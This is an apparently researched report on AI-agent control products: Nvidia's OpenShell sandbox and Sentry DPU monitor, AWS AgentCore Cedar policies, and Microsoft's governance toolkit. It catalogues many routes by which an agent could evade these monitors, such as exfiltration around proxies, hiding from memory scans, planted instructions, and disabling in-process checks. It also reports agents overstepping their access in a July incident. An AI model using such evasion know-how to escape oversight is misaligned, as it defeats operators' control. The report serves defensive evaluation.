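Most of Nvidia's other inspected examples set `enforce`, but Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lists `api.github.com:443:read-only:rest`, a shorthand with no enforcement value, as valid. OpenShell already rejects entries that turn on inspection without any access rules. It could also reject entries with no enforcement value, so that the operator has to choose one.

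A company already using OpenShell can check for this by searching its policy files for hosts that lack the line `enforcement: enforce`. Some may lack it for good reason, because an operator is still testing the rules. The rest are cases (b) and (c).

### What a working request rule still lets through

Even in case (d), the agent can leak part of the sales table by writing it into the path of a GET request. The read-only preset also depends on the server not changing data in response to a GET request, which some badly designed servers do.

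Rules on methods and paths work badly when the body of a request determines what it does. A GraphQL client can list projects or delete one with the same POST to the same path, so Nvidia advises using the GraphQL setting, which reads the operation. In May, Nvidia described its SQL setting as audit-only and did not recommend it. The current guide suggests a plain connection for databases, with no request rules. If the sales agent can connect to the sales database, only the permissions of its database account can stop it from deleting a table.

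### Files

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict which files it and any programs it starts can access. OpenShell uses it to give the agent read-only access to one list of folders and read and write access to another. The agent can't access files outside those folders.

Until recently, a sandbox could start without Landlock. Under `best_effort`, the default setting in May 2026, OpenShell logged a warning and started the agent anyway if the kernel did not support Landlock or if OpenShell could not open any of the listed folders. Nvidia called this setting appropriate for most deployments. An operator who wanted the start to fail had to choose `hard_requirement`. By June, Nvidia's security guide recommended `best_effort` for development and `hard_requirement` wherever any gap in file isolation was unacceptable. The guide also stated that without Landlock, the agent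 could open any file that its user account could.

The November guide describes a mandatory baseline that OpenShell applies before any of the agent's code runs. Neither setting relaxes this baseline, and the sandbox does not start if the kernel can't enforce it. Enforcement requires Linux 6.2 or an older kernel to which the distribution has added the same Landlock features.

This change makes the baseline fail closed, but the operator's own folder rules, which add to it, still default to `best_effort`. The baseline always keeps OpenShell's private files out of the agent's reach, but it doesn't cover, for example, a payroll folder among the agent's working files. If the operator adds a rule to hide that folder and OpenShell can't apply the added rules in full, it raises a high-severity alert and starts anyway, and the agent may be able to read the payroll. Setting `hard_requirement` makes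 OpenShell refuse to start instead.

### System calls and privileges

Seccomp, another Linux feature, blocks a list of system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. OpenShell's list includes calls that attach new file systems, read another program's memory or load code into the kernel, all of which can help an agent escape. Operators can't edit the list or switch it off. They can choose the account the agent runs under, but OpenShell rejects the administrator account.

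The startup order matters because an agent that ran for even a second before the restrictions applied could do things they would have blocked. In Nvidia's sequence, the runtime first checks that it has no special privileges, and the supervisor confirms the boundary. The file and system-call restrictions then take effect, and the agent's code runs last.

This layer has also become stricter this year. Nvidia's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology* describes how OpenShell ran in July on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The agent's container had several powerful Linux privileges because the supervisor ran in the same container and needed them to set up its controls. OpenShell removed them from the agent before starting it, but an attacker who took over the supervisor would have gained them. By November, the runtime started with no special privileges and refused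 to run in an environment that granted any.

### Credentials

OpenShell withholds real keys from the agent so that the agent can't leak them. When the sales agent needs to log in to the report server, OpenShell gives it a placeholder, a piece of text that is meaningless on its own. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only when the request goes to a host, port and path that the operator has authorised for that key. If the agent sends the placeholder to a file-sharing site, the site doesn't get the key.

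By default, a sandbox has no keys. An operator has to attach each service, and the network policy also has to allow the connection. For services with attached keys, the proxy rejects connections it can't inspect unless the operator sets an exception called `allow_uninspected_credentials`. Nvidia advises using that exception rarely.

The placeholder protects the key from theft but not from misuse. In case (c), the proxy would presumably put the real key into the forbidden DELETE request before forwarding it, so the agent could delete reports with a key it had never seen. A key with read-only permission on the server is therefore a better safeguard than a read-only line in a policy that might be in audit mode.

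### What OpenShell leaves to the operator

On Kubernetes, part of the network barrier is outside OpenShell's control. OpenShell relies on Kubernetes network policies to block every route except its own channel. Kubernetes accepts these policies even if the cluster's network plugin ignores them, in which case one independent barrier against direct connections is missing. Nvidia therefore tells operators to verify that their plugin enforces the policies for both incoming and outgoing traffic, and to restrict who can change them.

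Another protection on Kubernetes is off by default. It maps the administrator account inside a container to an ordinary account on the host, so an agent that escaped would have little power there. Nvidia recommends turning it on for clusters without GPUs but advises testing it first on clusters with GPUs, because it has not verified that the feature works with its own GPU plugin.

Operators also have to configure the logs. Nvidia points out that OpenShell logs all policy events at the "info" level, however serious they are, so an operator who displays only warnings will miss them. In audit mode, a violation could then go through without anybody seeing it, even though OpenShell had recorded it.

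Changing a policy does not always stop what is already under way. According to the May documentation on custom policies, a new rule applies to the next connection or the next inspected web request, but it does not interrupt a raw stream, such as an open database connection, that the proxy is already forwarding. An operator who removes a host in an emergency may therefore have to shut down the sandbox as well. Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* adds that a sandbox keeps its last working settings if it can't fetch new ones from the gateway, the server that manages it. Any permission that the operator has just tried to revoke then stays in force.

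### The security bulletin of August 2026

On 25 August 2026, about a month before the platform's launch, Nvidia disclosed and patched 18 flaws in OpenShell and in NemoClaw, a package that combines OpenShell with the OpenClaw agent. Six were in OpenShell, and two of those were critical, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report on Nvidia's bulletin. The scores below use a standard scale that runs to 10. Five of the scores come from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) and the Croatian agency's parallel entries, and the sixth comes from Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65086*.

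| Flaw | Severity | Part of OpenShell affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65093 | 9.9 (critical) | The sandbox boundary | CERT.hr |
| CVE-2026-65083 | 9.9 (critical) | The interface that creates sandboxes | CERT.hr |
| CVE-2026-65091 | 8.8 (high) | The handling of a malicious gateway | CERT.hr |
| CVE-2026-65092 | 8.5 (high) | The request rules | CERT.hr |
| CVE-2026-65086 | 6.8 (medium) | The component that runs commands in a sandbox | Shodan |
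| CVE-2026-65085 | 5.2 (medium) | The proxy for model traffic | CERT.hr |

The first flaw could let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected, so a company still running one of them needs to update. In *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised users the next day to apply the updates.

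Nvidia's later promise of controls that an agent "cannot modify or bypass" was false for those versions. The bulletin doesn't disprove the promise for patched versions, and customers should want vendors to find, publish and fix their flaws, as Nvidia did. Still, more flaws will probably emerge after the August batch, because the software is young and has changed a lot since the spring.

In a vulnerable version of OpenShell, the flaw in the request rules could let an attacker get around the policy in the DELETE example, case (d), even if the policy is correct. A statement that OpenShell blocks a certain request should therefore give the software version along with the policy.

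### What agents tell each other

After Nvidia presented OpenShell at its GTC conference in the spring, the security company Trend Micro praised how it isolates single agents but objected that it does not govern what agents tell each other. Many agents communicate with tools and other agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Suppose the sales agent reads a document with a planted instruction and asks a billing agent to refund a customer who is owed nothing. If the policy lists the billing agent's server, OpenShell lets the request through without checking whether the refund makes sense or what prompted it. Trend Micro has a similar objection about memory, since an instruction planted in an agent's stored notes may cause harm weeks later.

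Trend Micro sells security products that compete for the same budgets, and its article recommends buying an additional layer that inspects tool use. But its objection is consistent with Nvidia's own documentation. OpenShell's rules cover hosts, programs, methods, paths and GraphQL operations. MCP messages over the web usually travel as POST requests to a single path, so a rule on methods and paths that allows the harmless messages also allows the harmful ones.

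The article cites a scan of more than 9,000 MCP servers in which 43% had a flaw that could let outsiders run commands. That is a good reason to distrust such servers, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed against agents in OpenShell. Trend Micro also overstates the problem when it calls OpenShell "completely blind" to what happens between agents. An operator can prevent the sales and billing agents from communicating directly by leaving the billing agent's server off the sales agent's list. The problem arises only when a company needs the two agents to communicate.

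Trend Micro itself calls the gap a limit of scope, not a design flaw, and Nvidia describes a similar scope. In *How OpenShell Works*, Nvidia takes responsibility for files, privileges, network traffic, credentials and security logs inside the sandbox. It leaves identity systems, secret stores and machine scheduling to the platforms that already handle them. Neither list includes judging what a message means, so the customer has to arrange that. In the refund example, the safest place for a limit is the billing system, which can cap refunds or require a person's approval no matter which agent makes the request.

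## Judging a monitor that runs on separate hardware

OpenShell normally runs on the same server as the agent it restricts, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and took over the server could also shut OpenShell down. One of the flaws that Nvidia patched in August might have allowed such an escape. Nvidia built Sentry for cases where an agent takes over the server, and runs it on a DPU, which is in effect a second computer inside the server.

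### A second computer on the network card

A DPU has its own processor cores, memory and operating system, and Nvidia's version can inspect and alter passing traffic, according to Cisco's *Agent Support for NVIDIA Bluefield Networking Platform*. The networking company Tetrate tested a BlueField-3, the model before the one Sentry uses. It ran Ubuntu Linux and had 16 Arm cores and 32 GB of memory, roughly comparable to a good laptop.

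On a shared machine, a program with administrator rights can stop any other program, edit its files or change what the kernel reports to it. Those actions have no effect on a monitor that runs on a card with its own kernel. To disable that monitor, an agent would have to find a flaw in the software that handles the agent's packets, in the connection between the card and the server, or in the system that staff use to manage the card.

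Nvidia claims, in a post about its DPU security tools, that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies that BlueField enforces. Separate hardware is a good reason to believe the part about tampering, since the DPU comes closer to being tamperproof, in Anderson's terms, than software on the agent's own machine. Attackers can still bypass the policies if the cables or settings let anything go around the card, in which case the system fails Anderson's requirement that the monitor be invoked every time. He also requires a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and a Linux computer running a web proxy is far too big for that.

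### Sentry's components and two related tools

Nvidia builds Sentry with DOCA, its software toolkit for DPUs. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) names two DOCA components that Sentry uses, Tower and Argus. DOCA also contains Flow and Vault, which Nvidia had earlier described as part of the same security range, so a buyer should ask whether a given Sentry installation includes them.

| Tool | What it does | Records or blocks |
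|---|---|---|
| Tower | Decrypts the agent's network requests and compares them with rules | Blocks, before the request leaves |
| Argus | Reads the server's memory and reports what programs are doing | Records and raises alerts |
| Flow | Filters network packets by address, port and connection | Blocks, once somebody has programmed the rules |
| Vault | Checks requests to open, read or write files in network storage | Blocks, before the program gets the file |

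Tower is a proxy that Nvidia built on the open-source program Envoy. The agent's encrypted connection ends at Tower, which reads the request and evaluates it with OPA, the rule engine that OpenShell also uses. Tower could therefore block the sales table even if the agent had disabled OpenShell. Tower would not help if the operator had given both layers the same mistaken policy. Its rules can also use Argus, for example to accept requests only from a container whose fingerprint matches an approved version.

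Sentry can also have AI models classify the agent's traffic, either inline or out of band. An inline classifier can hold a request until it has classified it, while an out-of-band classifier may only flag a request after it has been sent. Nvidia also calls Sentry as a whole "out of band", meaning that it runs outside the server. A buyer therefore can't tell from the phrase "out-of-band enforcement" whether requests are checked before or after they take effect.

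Developers can use the Flow library to build firewalls that run in the card's hardware. Nvidia says these work on encrypted traffic too, which is plausible because addresses and ports stay readable. But such a firewall can't distinguish a harmless report from the payroll if both are uploaded to the same host.

Vault makes network storage look like a local drive, so that file requests pass through the DPU. It uses information from Argus about which program made each request to allow or refuse it before any data moves. For example, it could let the report script read last night's log and refuse the same file to every other program. Vault only handles files, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting rows in a database. It also relies on Argus to identify programs, so an attacker who gets Argus to misidentify a program may get past Vault as well.

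### Reading the server's memory from outside

According to Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus first identifies the server's Linux kernel version so that it can locate the kernel's lists of programs, files and connections in memory. Running on the DPU, it then reads those parts of memory directly and compares their contents with a set of rules. Argus needs no extra software on the server, so the agent has no monitoring program there to find and stop.

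The guide lists dozens of messages that Argus can send. One high-severity alert reports a program that was not in the original container image, and another reports a program that takes its input from a remote machine, a common sign of a break-in. None of the listed functions blocks anything, so another part of Sentry or the company's own security software has to act on the alert.

Argus also scans repeatedly, and the operator sets the delay between scans. If the delay is one second and the agent runs a program that finishes in 50 milliseconds, an instantaneous scan would have a 5% chance of catching the program while it ran. The real odds are better because a closed connection or a typed command can leave traces in memory for a while, but Argus can still miss short-lived programs.

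The server's memory, which Nvidia calls "the authoritative source of truth" about what the system is doing, is reliable only while the kernel is intact. An agent that has taken over the kernel can't switch Argus off, but it can change the lists Argus reads, for instance by removing its own program from them. Argus has an alert for hidden programs, but one alert doesn't cover every variation of this trick.

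A bigger problem for AI agents is deciding what counts as normal. Nvidia's guide assumes that containers made from the same image should behave alike, and treats any deviation as suspicious. That suits a web server that does the same job all day, but an agent may download code and build new tools while it works, as Nvidia (2026) notes in a post published on the same day as its account of Sentry. Treating every new program as an attack will soon make the alerts useless. But if the operator approves Python without checking what its scripts do, Argus will report the sales agent's forbidden upload as one more connection by an approved program.

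The guide documents several narrower gaps:

- Argus monitors Linux servers and, among command shells, only bash. Its network messages cover TCP connections, which leaves out the UDP packets that computers normally use to look up web addresses.
- The operator sets maximum numbers of programs, threads and open files. Argus sends a medium-severity message when it reaches one. Crowded servers make this more likely, and Nvidia reports that one rack can run more than 11,000 agent environments at once.
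- Argus doesn't send its findings to other systems until the operator turns that on. Until then they stay in logs on the DPU, which keeps a limited number of old files. An agent that started thousands of pointless programs might push the important entries out.
- If Argus breaks down, it reports that it is offline. The guide describes nothing that would stop the agent in the meantime, so as a recorder it fails open.

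### What the DPU can't read or never receives

The DPU can record the destination, amount and time of traffic that crosses the card. It can read the content only if Tower decrypts it, which requires the programs on the server to accept Tower's certificate in place of the website's own. Some programs reject Tower's certificate, and the operator then has to either break them or exempt them from inspection. An agent can also encrypt the sales table with its own key before uploading it. After Tower removed the outer layer of encryption, the data would still be scrambled. A strict rule could reject all such data, but it would also reject many compressed and encrypted files that the company wants to send.

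An agent that corrupts a report on the server's own disk sends no packets. Argus may report the changed file, but only after the damage is done. Two agents on one server may also be able to exchange messages without using the network card, depending on how the operator set up the network.

In large AI systems, some traffic between servers also bypasses the DPU. WWT, a reseller, explains that graphics chips in the same rack exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, which doesn't pass through a DPU. Traffic on InfiniBand, a type of network some companies use for large training runs, doesn't pass through BlueField-4 either, although Argus still gathers some information about it. Ethernet traffic between racks does pass through BlueField-4. Nvidia's Astra system lets BlueField-4 manage the server's other network cards, which gives the DPU some control over routes whose packets it never handles. These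 routes hardly matter for an office agent, but they matter much more to a lab that wants to monitor its models during training, the use that reporters asked Boitano about in September.

Tower's fixed rules, like OpenShell's, can't catch permitted requests with a harmful meaning, such as the sales agent's request for an unjustified refund. Sentry's AI classifiers might catch some of them, but Nvidia's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that attackers routinely get around AI judges through social engineering and gradual manipulation. The finding is based on six months of assessments by Nvidia's red team, which attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, and not on a test of Sentry's classifiers. Running a classifier on a separate chip protects it from being switched off but not from manipulation, because the text it judges still comes from the agent.

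### The only path to the model

Nvidia says the DPU in its Vera Rubin systems sits on the server's only path to the model. The agent's harness and the model run on different machines, so the text of every round must pass through the DPU in both directions. This is probably the design's best feature, because it provides a record of instructions and tool calls that doesn't depend on the agent's own logs. It's also an effective way to stop an agent, since a harness that can't reach the model gets no further tool calls.

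Cutting the agent's path to the model doesn't stop a script that the agent has already started, so a quarantine also has to cut the server's other connections or stop its programs. An agent might also download a small open model and run it on the server. Even if the server has only one path to the model, it may reach other systems through a second network card, a management port, or a route that an operator has added and Nvidia's diagram doesn't show.

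Many companies use models that run in somebody else's data centre. Nvidia's diagram of its OpenShell Reference Architecture, the larger design that incorporated Sentry in October, shows the DPU between the agent and models from makers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the agent runs on a company server whose only outbound connection is through the DPU, Tower can inspect its requests to Claude or GPT like any other requests.

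However, some model providers also offer tools that run on their own servers, such as web search or code execution. When a model uses one of these, the company's DPU handles only the request and the answer. The company would have to switch those tools off or rely on the provider's controls. A DPU is no help if the whole agent runs in another company's cloud. It also can't reach code that an agent has left elsewhere. In July OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. A DPU at OpenAI could have cut the agents' connections to those servers, but it couldn't have stopped code already running there.

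The name of the October design may mislead buyers. Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, reports that the design covers edge systems (computers outside the data centre) as well as company infrastructure. But Sentry needs a BlueField-4, so a machine that runs OpenShell without one has no hardware monitor.

### How much gets out in 10 milliseconds

Nvidia advertises "millisecond-scale quarantine". Suppose that means 10 milliseconds, and that the agent has a connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second. With eight bits to a byte, the sums are short:

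10,000,000,000 bits per second × 0.01 seconds = 100,000,000 bits = 12.5 megabytes

100 bytes × 8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 80 nanoseconds

So a 100-byte password takes 80 nanoseconds to send, and 125,000 of them would fit into the time that the quarantine takes.

| Time until the traffic stops | What can leave at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| 80 nanoseconds | 100 bytes, enough for a password |
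| 10 milliseconds | 12.5 megabytes |
| 1.01 seconds (a one-second wait for the next scan, then 10 milliseconds) | About 1.26 gigabytes |
| 30 minutes (the time OpenAI now gives staff to rule out a false alarm) | 2.25 terabytes |

Speed matters for large thefts. If the sales table is 40 megabytes, a quarantine that takes effect 10 milliseconds after the upload begins lets out about a third of it on a 10-gigabit line and about 3% on a 1-gigabit line. A new encrypted connection usually needs two round trips before any data moves, which takes 80 milliseconds if the server is 20 milliseconds away in each direction. A monitor that reacted to the first packet could therefore cut the agent off before any of the file had left. That advantage disappears if the connection is already open, or if the agent hides the password in a web address that it looks up, because the first packet then carries the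 secret.

Only a check before sending prevents the loss of a small secret. Tower can provide that check if its rules cover the request, and quarantine is for whatever the rules missed.

These sums start the clock at the forbidden action. Nvidia may start it later, since an AI-written summary at the top of its October post on the architecture describes quarantine "within milliseconds when policy violations are detected". 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a more generous version of Nvidia's claim, in which Sentry isolates an agent within milliseconds if it tries to break its limits. The full delay has three parts:

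total delay = wait for the next scan + time to recognise the violation + time to quarantine

Going by the summary, Nvidia's figure in milliseconds covers only the last part of the delay. For detection, Nvidia (2026) gives a ratio, "up to 1,000x faster" than existing tools that also work without software on the server. At 1,000x, detection would take 0.6 seconds if the existing tool takes ten minutes, or 10 milliseconds if it takes ten seconds. The Argus guide gives neither a default delay between scans nor a typical detection time. The first part of the delay may be the longest of the three if Argus has to find the violation in memory, but it drops out if Tower spots the violation in a request that it is holding.

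### What the buyer still has to trust

Moving the monitor to a DPU removes most of the server's software from the trusted computing base, at least for Tower's checks. It also adds the DPU, and everything that runs on it or manages it, to that base.

| Part | Who supplies it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| DPU chip and firmware | Nvidia | How it behaves in tests, and which firmware version it reports |
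| The DPU's operating system | Ubuntu Linux on Tetrate's BlueField-3 | Most of the source code |
| Envoy and OPA | Open-source projects | The source code |
| Tower, Argus and the AI classifiers | Nvidia | How they behave in tests; more only if Nvidia provides the source code |
| Management software | Nvidia | Its settings, and who has an account |
| Keys | Nvidia for the chip, the operator for decrypting traffic | Who holds the operator's keys and where |
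| Rules | The operator | Everything |
| The server's kernel (for Argus's findings) | The Linux distribution | Most of the source code, but not whether an attacker has altered the running copy |

Some of the protection Nvidia describes as "in silicon" does run in the card's hardware, such as Flow's packet filtering. But in Tetrate's test on the BlueField-3, Envoy applied all its rules about web requests in ordinary software on the Arm cores. Tower's use of Envoy suggests that it works the same way on BlueField-4. If so, its checks can have bugs and need updates, like any other software.

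The management software may be the easiest target. Nvidia offers a system that updates the firmware and installs the security services on thousands of DPUs, using the same tools that staff use for the rest of their infrastructure. An agent that stole an administrator's credentials for those tools could remove the monitor without attacking the hardware. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters in July. A company that buys a separate processor should also set up separate administrator accounts, and preferably a separate network, to manage the DPUs.

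The DPU is also a valuable target for attackers. Argus must run with full privileges on the card to read all of the server's memory, including any passwords and customer records that programs are using at the time. Tower needs a key that lets it impersonate other websites. An attacker who took over the DPU would gain both the memory access and the key.

Attestation helps with part of this. Nvidia says that the DPU's environment supports it and that Sentry produces attested records. But the key that signs an attestation normally comes from the chip's maker, so the evidence that Nvidia's software is intact would depend on Nvidia's hardware.

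Outsiders can check the rules more thoroughly than any other part of the system. OpenShell now includes a policy prover, which checks mathematically whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling set by the organisation. It can catch a policy that allows too much, provided the ceiling is sensible, but it does not verify the software on the DPU that applies the rules.

Two layers from one company are also less independent than they look. OpenShell and Sentry both use OPA, so a flaw in OPA could affect both. Nvidia also supplies the firmware, the monitor and the tools that manage them, and it earns money from the hardware. Nvidia isn't the only company using a DPU to check agents' traffic. Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes a gateway for MCP traffic that Marvell developed with Red Hat and F5 and that runs on Marvell's own DPU. A company that mixed suppliers would have to trust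 more firms, but a single firm's mistake would be less likely to disable both layers.

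## Where other vendors' tools make the decision

A company that wants a second supplier has many products to choose from, but they check an agent's actions in different places, which affects what they can miss. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, checks tool calls at a gateway before they reach the tool. A free Microsoft toolkit checks them inside the agent's own program. Other products use an AI model to judge actions, and dashboards report on agents without checking anything in advance. The earlier refund example, in which a planted instruction leads an agent to refund a customer who isn't owed the money, shows the differences.

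### A gateway between the agent and its tools

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its gateway forwards an agent's tool calls, and customers can attach a policy engine that allows or refuses each one. The engine runs outside the agent's code, so the agent can't change the rules by changing its own program. The policy feature left its trial phase in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

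Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language, or describe them in English for an AI model to translate. Each rule permits or forbids something. It names who is asking (the principal), the tool (the action) and the gateway (the resource), and can add conditions. These two rules, modelled on AWS's examples, allow refunds of up to $500 but none on orders more than 90 days old:

```
permit (
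  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Billing__refund",
  resource
) when { context.input.amount <= 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Billing__refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now
};
```

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the formula for combining them, and the order of the rules makes no difference:

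allowed = (at least one permit rule matches) and (no forbid rule matches)

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $450 on a 10-day-old order | Matches | Doesn't match | Allowed |
| Refund $600 on the same order | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Refused, because nothing permits it |
| Refund $450 on a 120-day-old order | Matches | Matches | Refused |
| Delete a customer's account | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Refused, because nothing permits it |

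The engine applies the rule as written, which may differ from what its writer meant. AWS's own example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for amounts below 500, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar's developers wrote a formal model of the language in Lean and used Lean to check their proofs about it, including one that the model refuses any request no rule permits. They also use automated tests to check that the production engine behaves like the model. This evidence is weaker than the seL4 proof, which covers the kernel's actual C code, but few products in this market offer anything close to it. AWS also analyses customers' rules mathematically. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which a new condition seems to tighten a discount rule, but the analysis shows that it loosens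 the rule and allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items.

Analyzing the rules can't show whether the facts in a request are true. In the forbid rule above, the order date comes from the tool call, which the model wrote. If the model gives a recent date for an old order, the engine allows the refund, and only a billing system that looks up the date itself would catch the error. The amount is safer, because the billing system pays out the same number that the engine checked. AWS similarly distinguishes a customer's tier, which comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter, from the details that the model fills in.

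Errors are another weak point, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces one. Ignoring a permit rule is harmless, since the request then has one fewer rule in its favour. But if a forbid rule fails, the request goes ahead as long as some permit rule matches. Suppose the refund tool treats the order date as optional and the agent leaves it out. The forbid rule that checks the date produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the refund goes through. Cedar's validator can detect this mistake in advance if it has a description of the tool's inputs, which AWS generates from the tool's own documentation. Customers should therefore look carefully at any rule whose author switched off the warnings.

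Standard Cedar rules also check each request separately, so ten refunds of $450 would all pass. AWS offers Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, for such cases. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that can require an earlier approval, count calls or keep a running total, over at most 24 hours. The customer's program supplies the session ID, and AWS warns that each new session starts a new count. Anyone who can start new sessions can therefore get around a limit of $500 per session. A daily cap in the billing system would still apply across sessions.

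### Two switches called LOG_ONLY

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that AgentCore has two LOG_ONLY settings that replace blocking with logging, one for a single rule and one for the whole engine. A rule can block a call only if the rule is set to ACTIVE and the engine to ENFORCE. If the engine is set to LOG_ONLY, it logs its decisions but the gateway does not enforce them, even for ACTIVE rules.

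AWS gives ENFORCE and ACTIVE as the defaults, whereas OpenShell's request rules start in audit mode. Programmers who configure an AWS gateway directly have to choose the engine's mode, because it is a required field in their reference, *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*. The field is optional in *GatewayPolicyEngineConfig*, part of an AWS toolkit for automated deployment, so teams that use the toolkit should check which mode their gateway is in.

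An auditor can still misread the settings. In AWS's example list of rules, a violence filter has the `status` "ACTIVE" even though it is in LOG_ONLY mode. The engine's mode is in the gateway's configuration, so the auditor has to check there too.

For each rule in LOG_ONLY mode, AWS counts the requests whose outcome would have changed if the rule had been active. According to AWS, a sustained zero means that activating the rule won't block current traffic. But a rule with a misspelt condition that never matches anything would also score zero, so a zero doesn't show that the rule works.

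### Calls that never reach the gateway

AWS calls the policy check "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but the same post limits enforcement to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent may have several ways to act without it:

- The gateway always lets through MCP prompts and resources, whatever the mode, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. Resources are data that a server offers for reading, so the policy engine would not check a request for a payroll file published as one.
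- AgentCore's harness gives every session a shell, for running commands, and a file editor. AWS's *Tools* explains that operators can remove them with a setting called `allowedTools`, but if they leave it out, the agent can use everything.
- Developers can attach a browser, a code interpreter or an outside MCP server directly to the harness. They can also define functions that run in the company's own program.
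- A separate interface runs commands on the agent's machine without going through the model. `allowedTools` has no effect on it, so AWS advises customers not to grant the permission it needs.

Agents on AgentCore's hosting service can also reach the public internet by default, according to AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*. With that access and a shell, the sales agent can upload the table with one command, and the gateway will have no record of it. The operator can prevent this by placing the agent in a private network with no route to the internet. That network still needs a connection to S3, AWS's file storage, so the operator should also limit where in S3 the agent can write.

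AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* says the gateway can also carry traffic to other agents and to models, but it is less clear how far the policy engine covers that traffic. The policy guide says the engine evaluates only calls to MCP tools. However, in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the consultancy Classmethod set up a policy engine on a gateway that connects to an agent over ordinary web requests. A company that relies on this coverage should send a forbidden request of each kind and check whether it gets through.

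### A library inside the agent's program

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. In the launch post, Microsoft (2026) called it the first toolkit to address all ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Developers add the toolkit to their agent's code, where it checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs.

One advantage of this location is that a library can check calls to tools on the agent's own machine, such as the shell. A gateway never receives those calls. The library is also fast. Microsoft measured under 0.1 milliseconds to evaluate the rules, although messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds.

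But the toolkit adds its controls "in the same process" as the agent, according to a later post (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Architecture* puts the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code, and says that common agent frameworks have the same boundary. Code in one process can usually change anything else in it, so if a tool runs model-written Python there, that code could alter the rules or switch off the check. The toolkit can also refuse to let the agent start a script as a separate program, but it can't follow the script once it is running, so the script can open connections that the toolkit doesn't check.

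For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container with the toolkit inside. The container limits the damage an agent can do if it gets past the rules, but it doesn't protect the rules from the agent, because they are in the same container. Buyers could miss this because the toolkit's components have names such as "Agent Hypervisor" and "execution rings", terms that normally refer to hardware protection. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit provides no operating-system or hardware isolation.

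The toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a rule, but it allows every action if no rules are loaded. Microsoft gives the example of a developer who installs the toolkit but forgets the policy files, and then sees the agent listed as "governed" on the dashboard. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can escape rules that refer to it by its usual one. Microsoft credits both findings to an outside red-team analysis by Periculo and recommends strict mode, which refuses anything that no rule allows. The list of limitations predates version 4.0 of the toolkit, so buyers should test what a current version does with no rules loaded.

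Even with good rules, the toolkit can allow two steps that look harmless separately but do harm together. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to read a customer database and to post to Slack, so it can post the customer list to a public channel. AWS's session rules could block the post if both calls went through the AWS gateway. The toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not what happened as a result, so the billing system is a better record of whether a refund was issued.

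The published test results don't show whether the toolkit would withstand an agent that tries to get around it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 ordinary ones. When only written safety instructions restrained the agents, 12 of the 45 adversarial scenarios (26.67%) succeeded. That is a good argument against relying on prompts alone, but it doesn't measure how well the toolkit resists code running in the same process. Microsoft also warns that the results of a related 30-scenario test are not general guarantees.

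### A model that judges text or actions

Neither Cedar rules nor Microsoft's toolkit can detect that a customer has no claim to a refund. In June 2026 AWS added AI filters from Bedrock Guardrails, its content-moderation service, to its gateway rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) presents them as a way to stop harmful content and leaks of sensitive information before they reach other systems. A filter scores text from 0 to 1, and the rule refuses the call if the score is above a threshold set by the AWS customer, such as 0.7.

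AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advertises "deterministic enforcement". The rule's comparison of the filter's score with a threshold is deterministic, but the score is a model's estimate and can be wrong. The filter also scores only the text that the rule passes to it. AWS's sample rule passes it the user's message, so the filter would not check an instruction planted in a document that the agent reads later. Even a filter that recognised planted instructions perfectly could not determine whether the customer deserved the refund.

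AWS recommends running a new filter in LOG_ONLY mode for days or weeks, then having people label samples of requests with high, low and middling scores. This works well for estimating false alarms but poorly for finding missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 low-scoring requests has at least a 90% chance of containing none, even if the filter misses every attack. The customer needs a separate set of known attacks, and AWS also suggests using a labelled test set where one exists.

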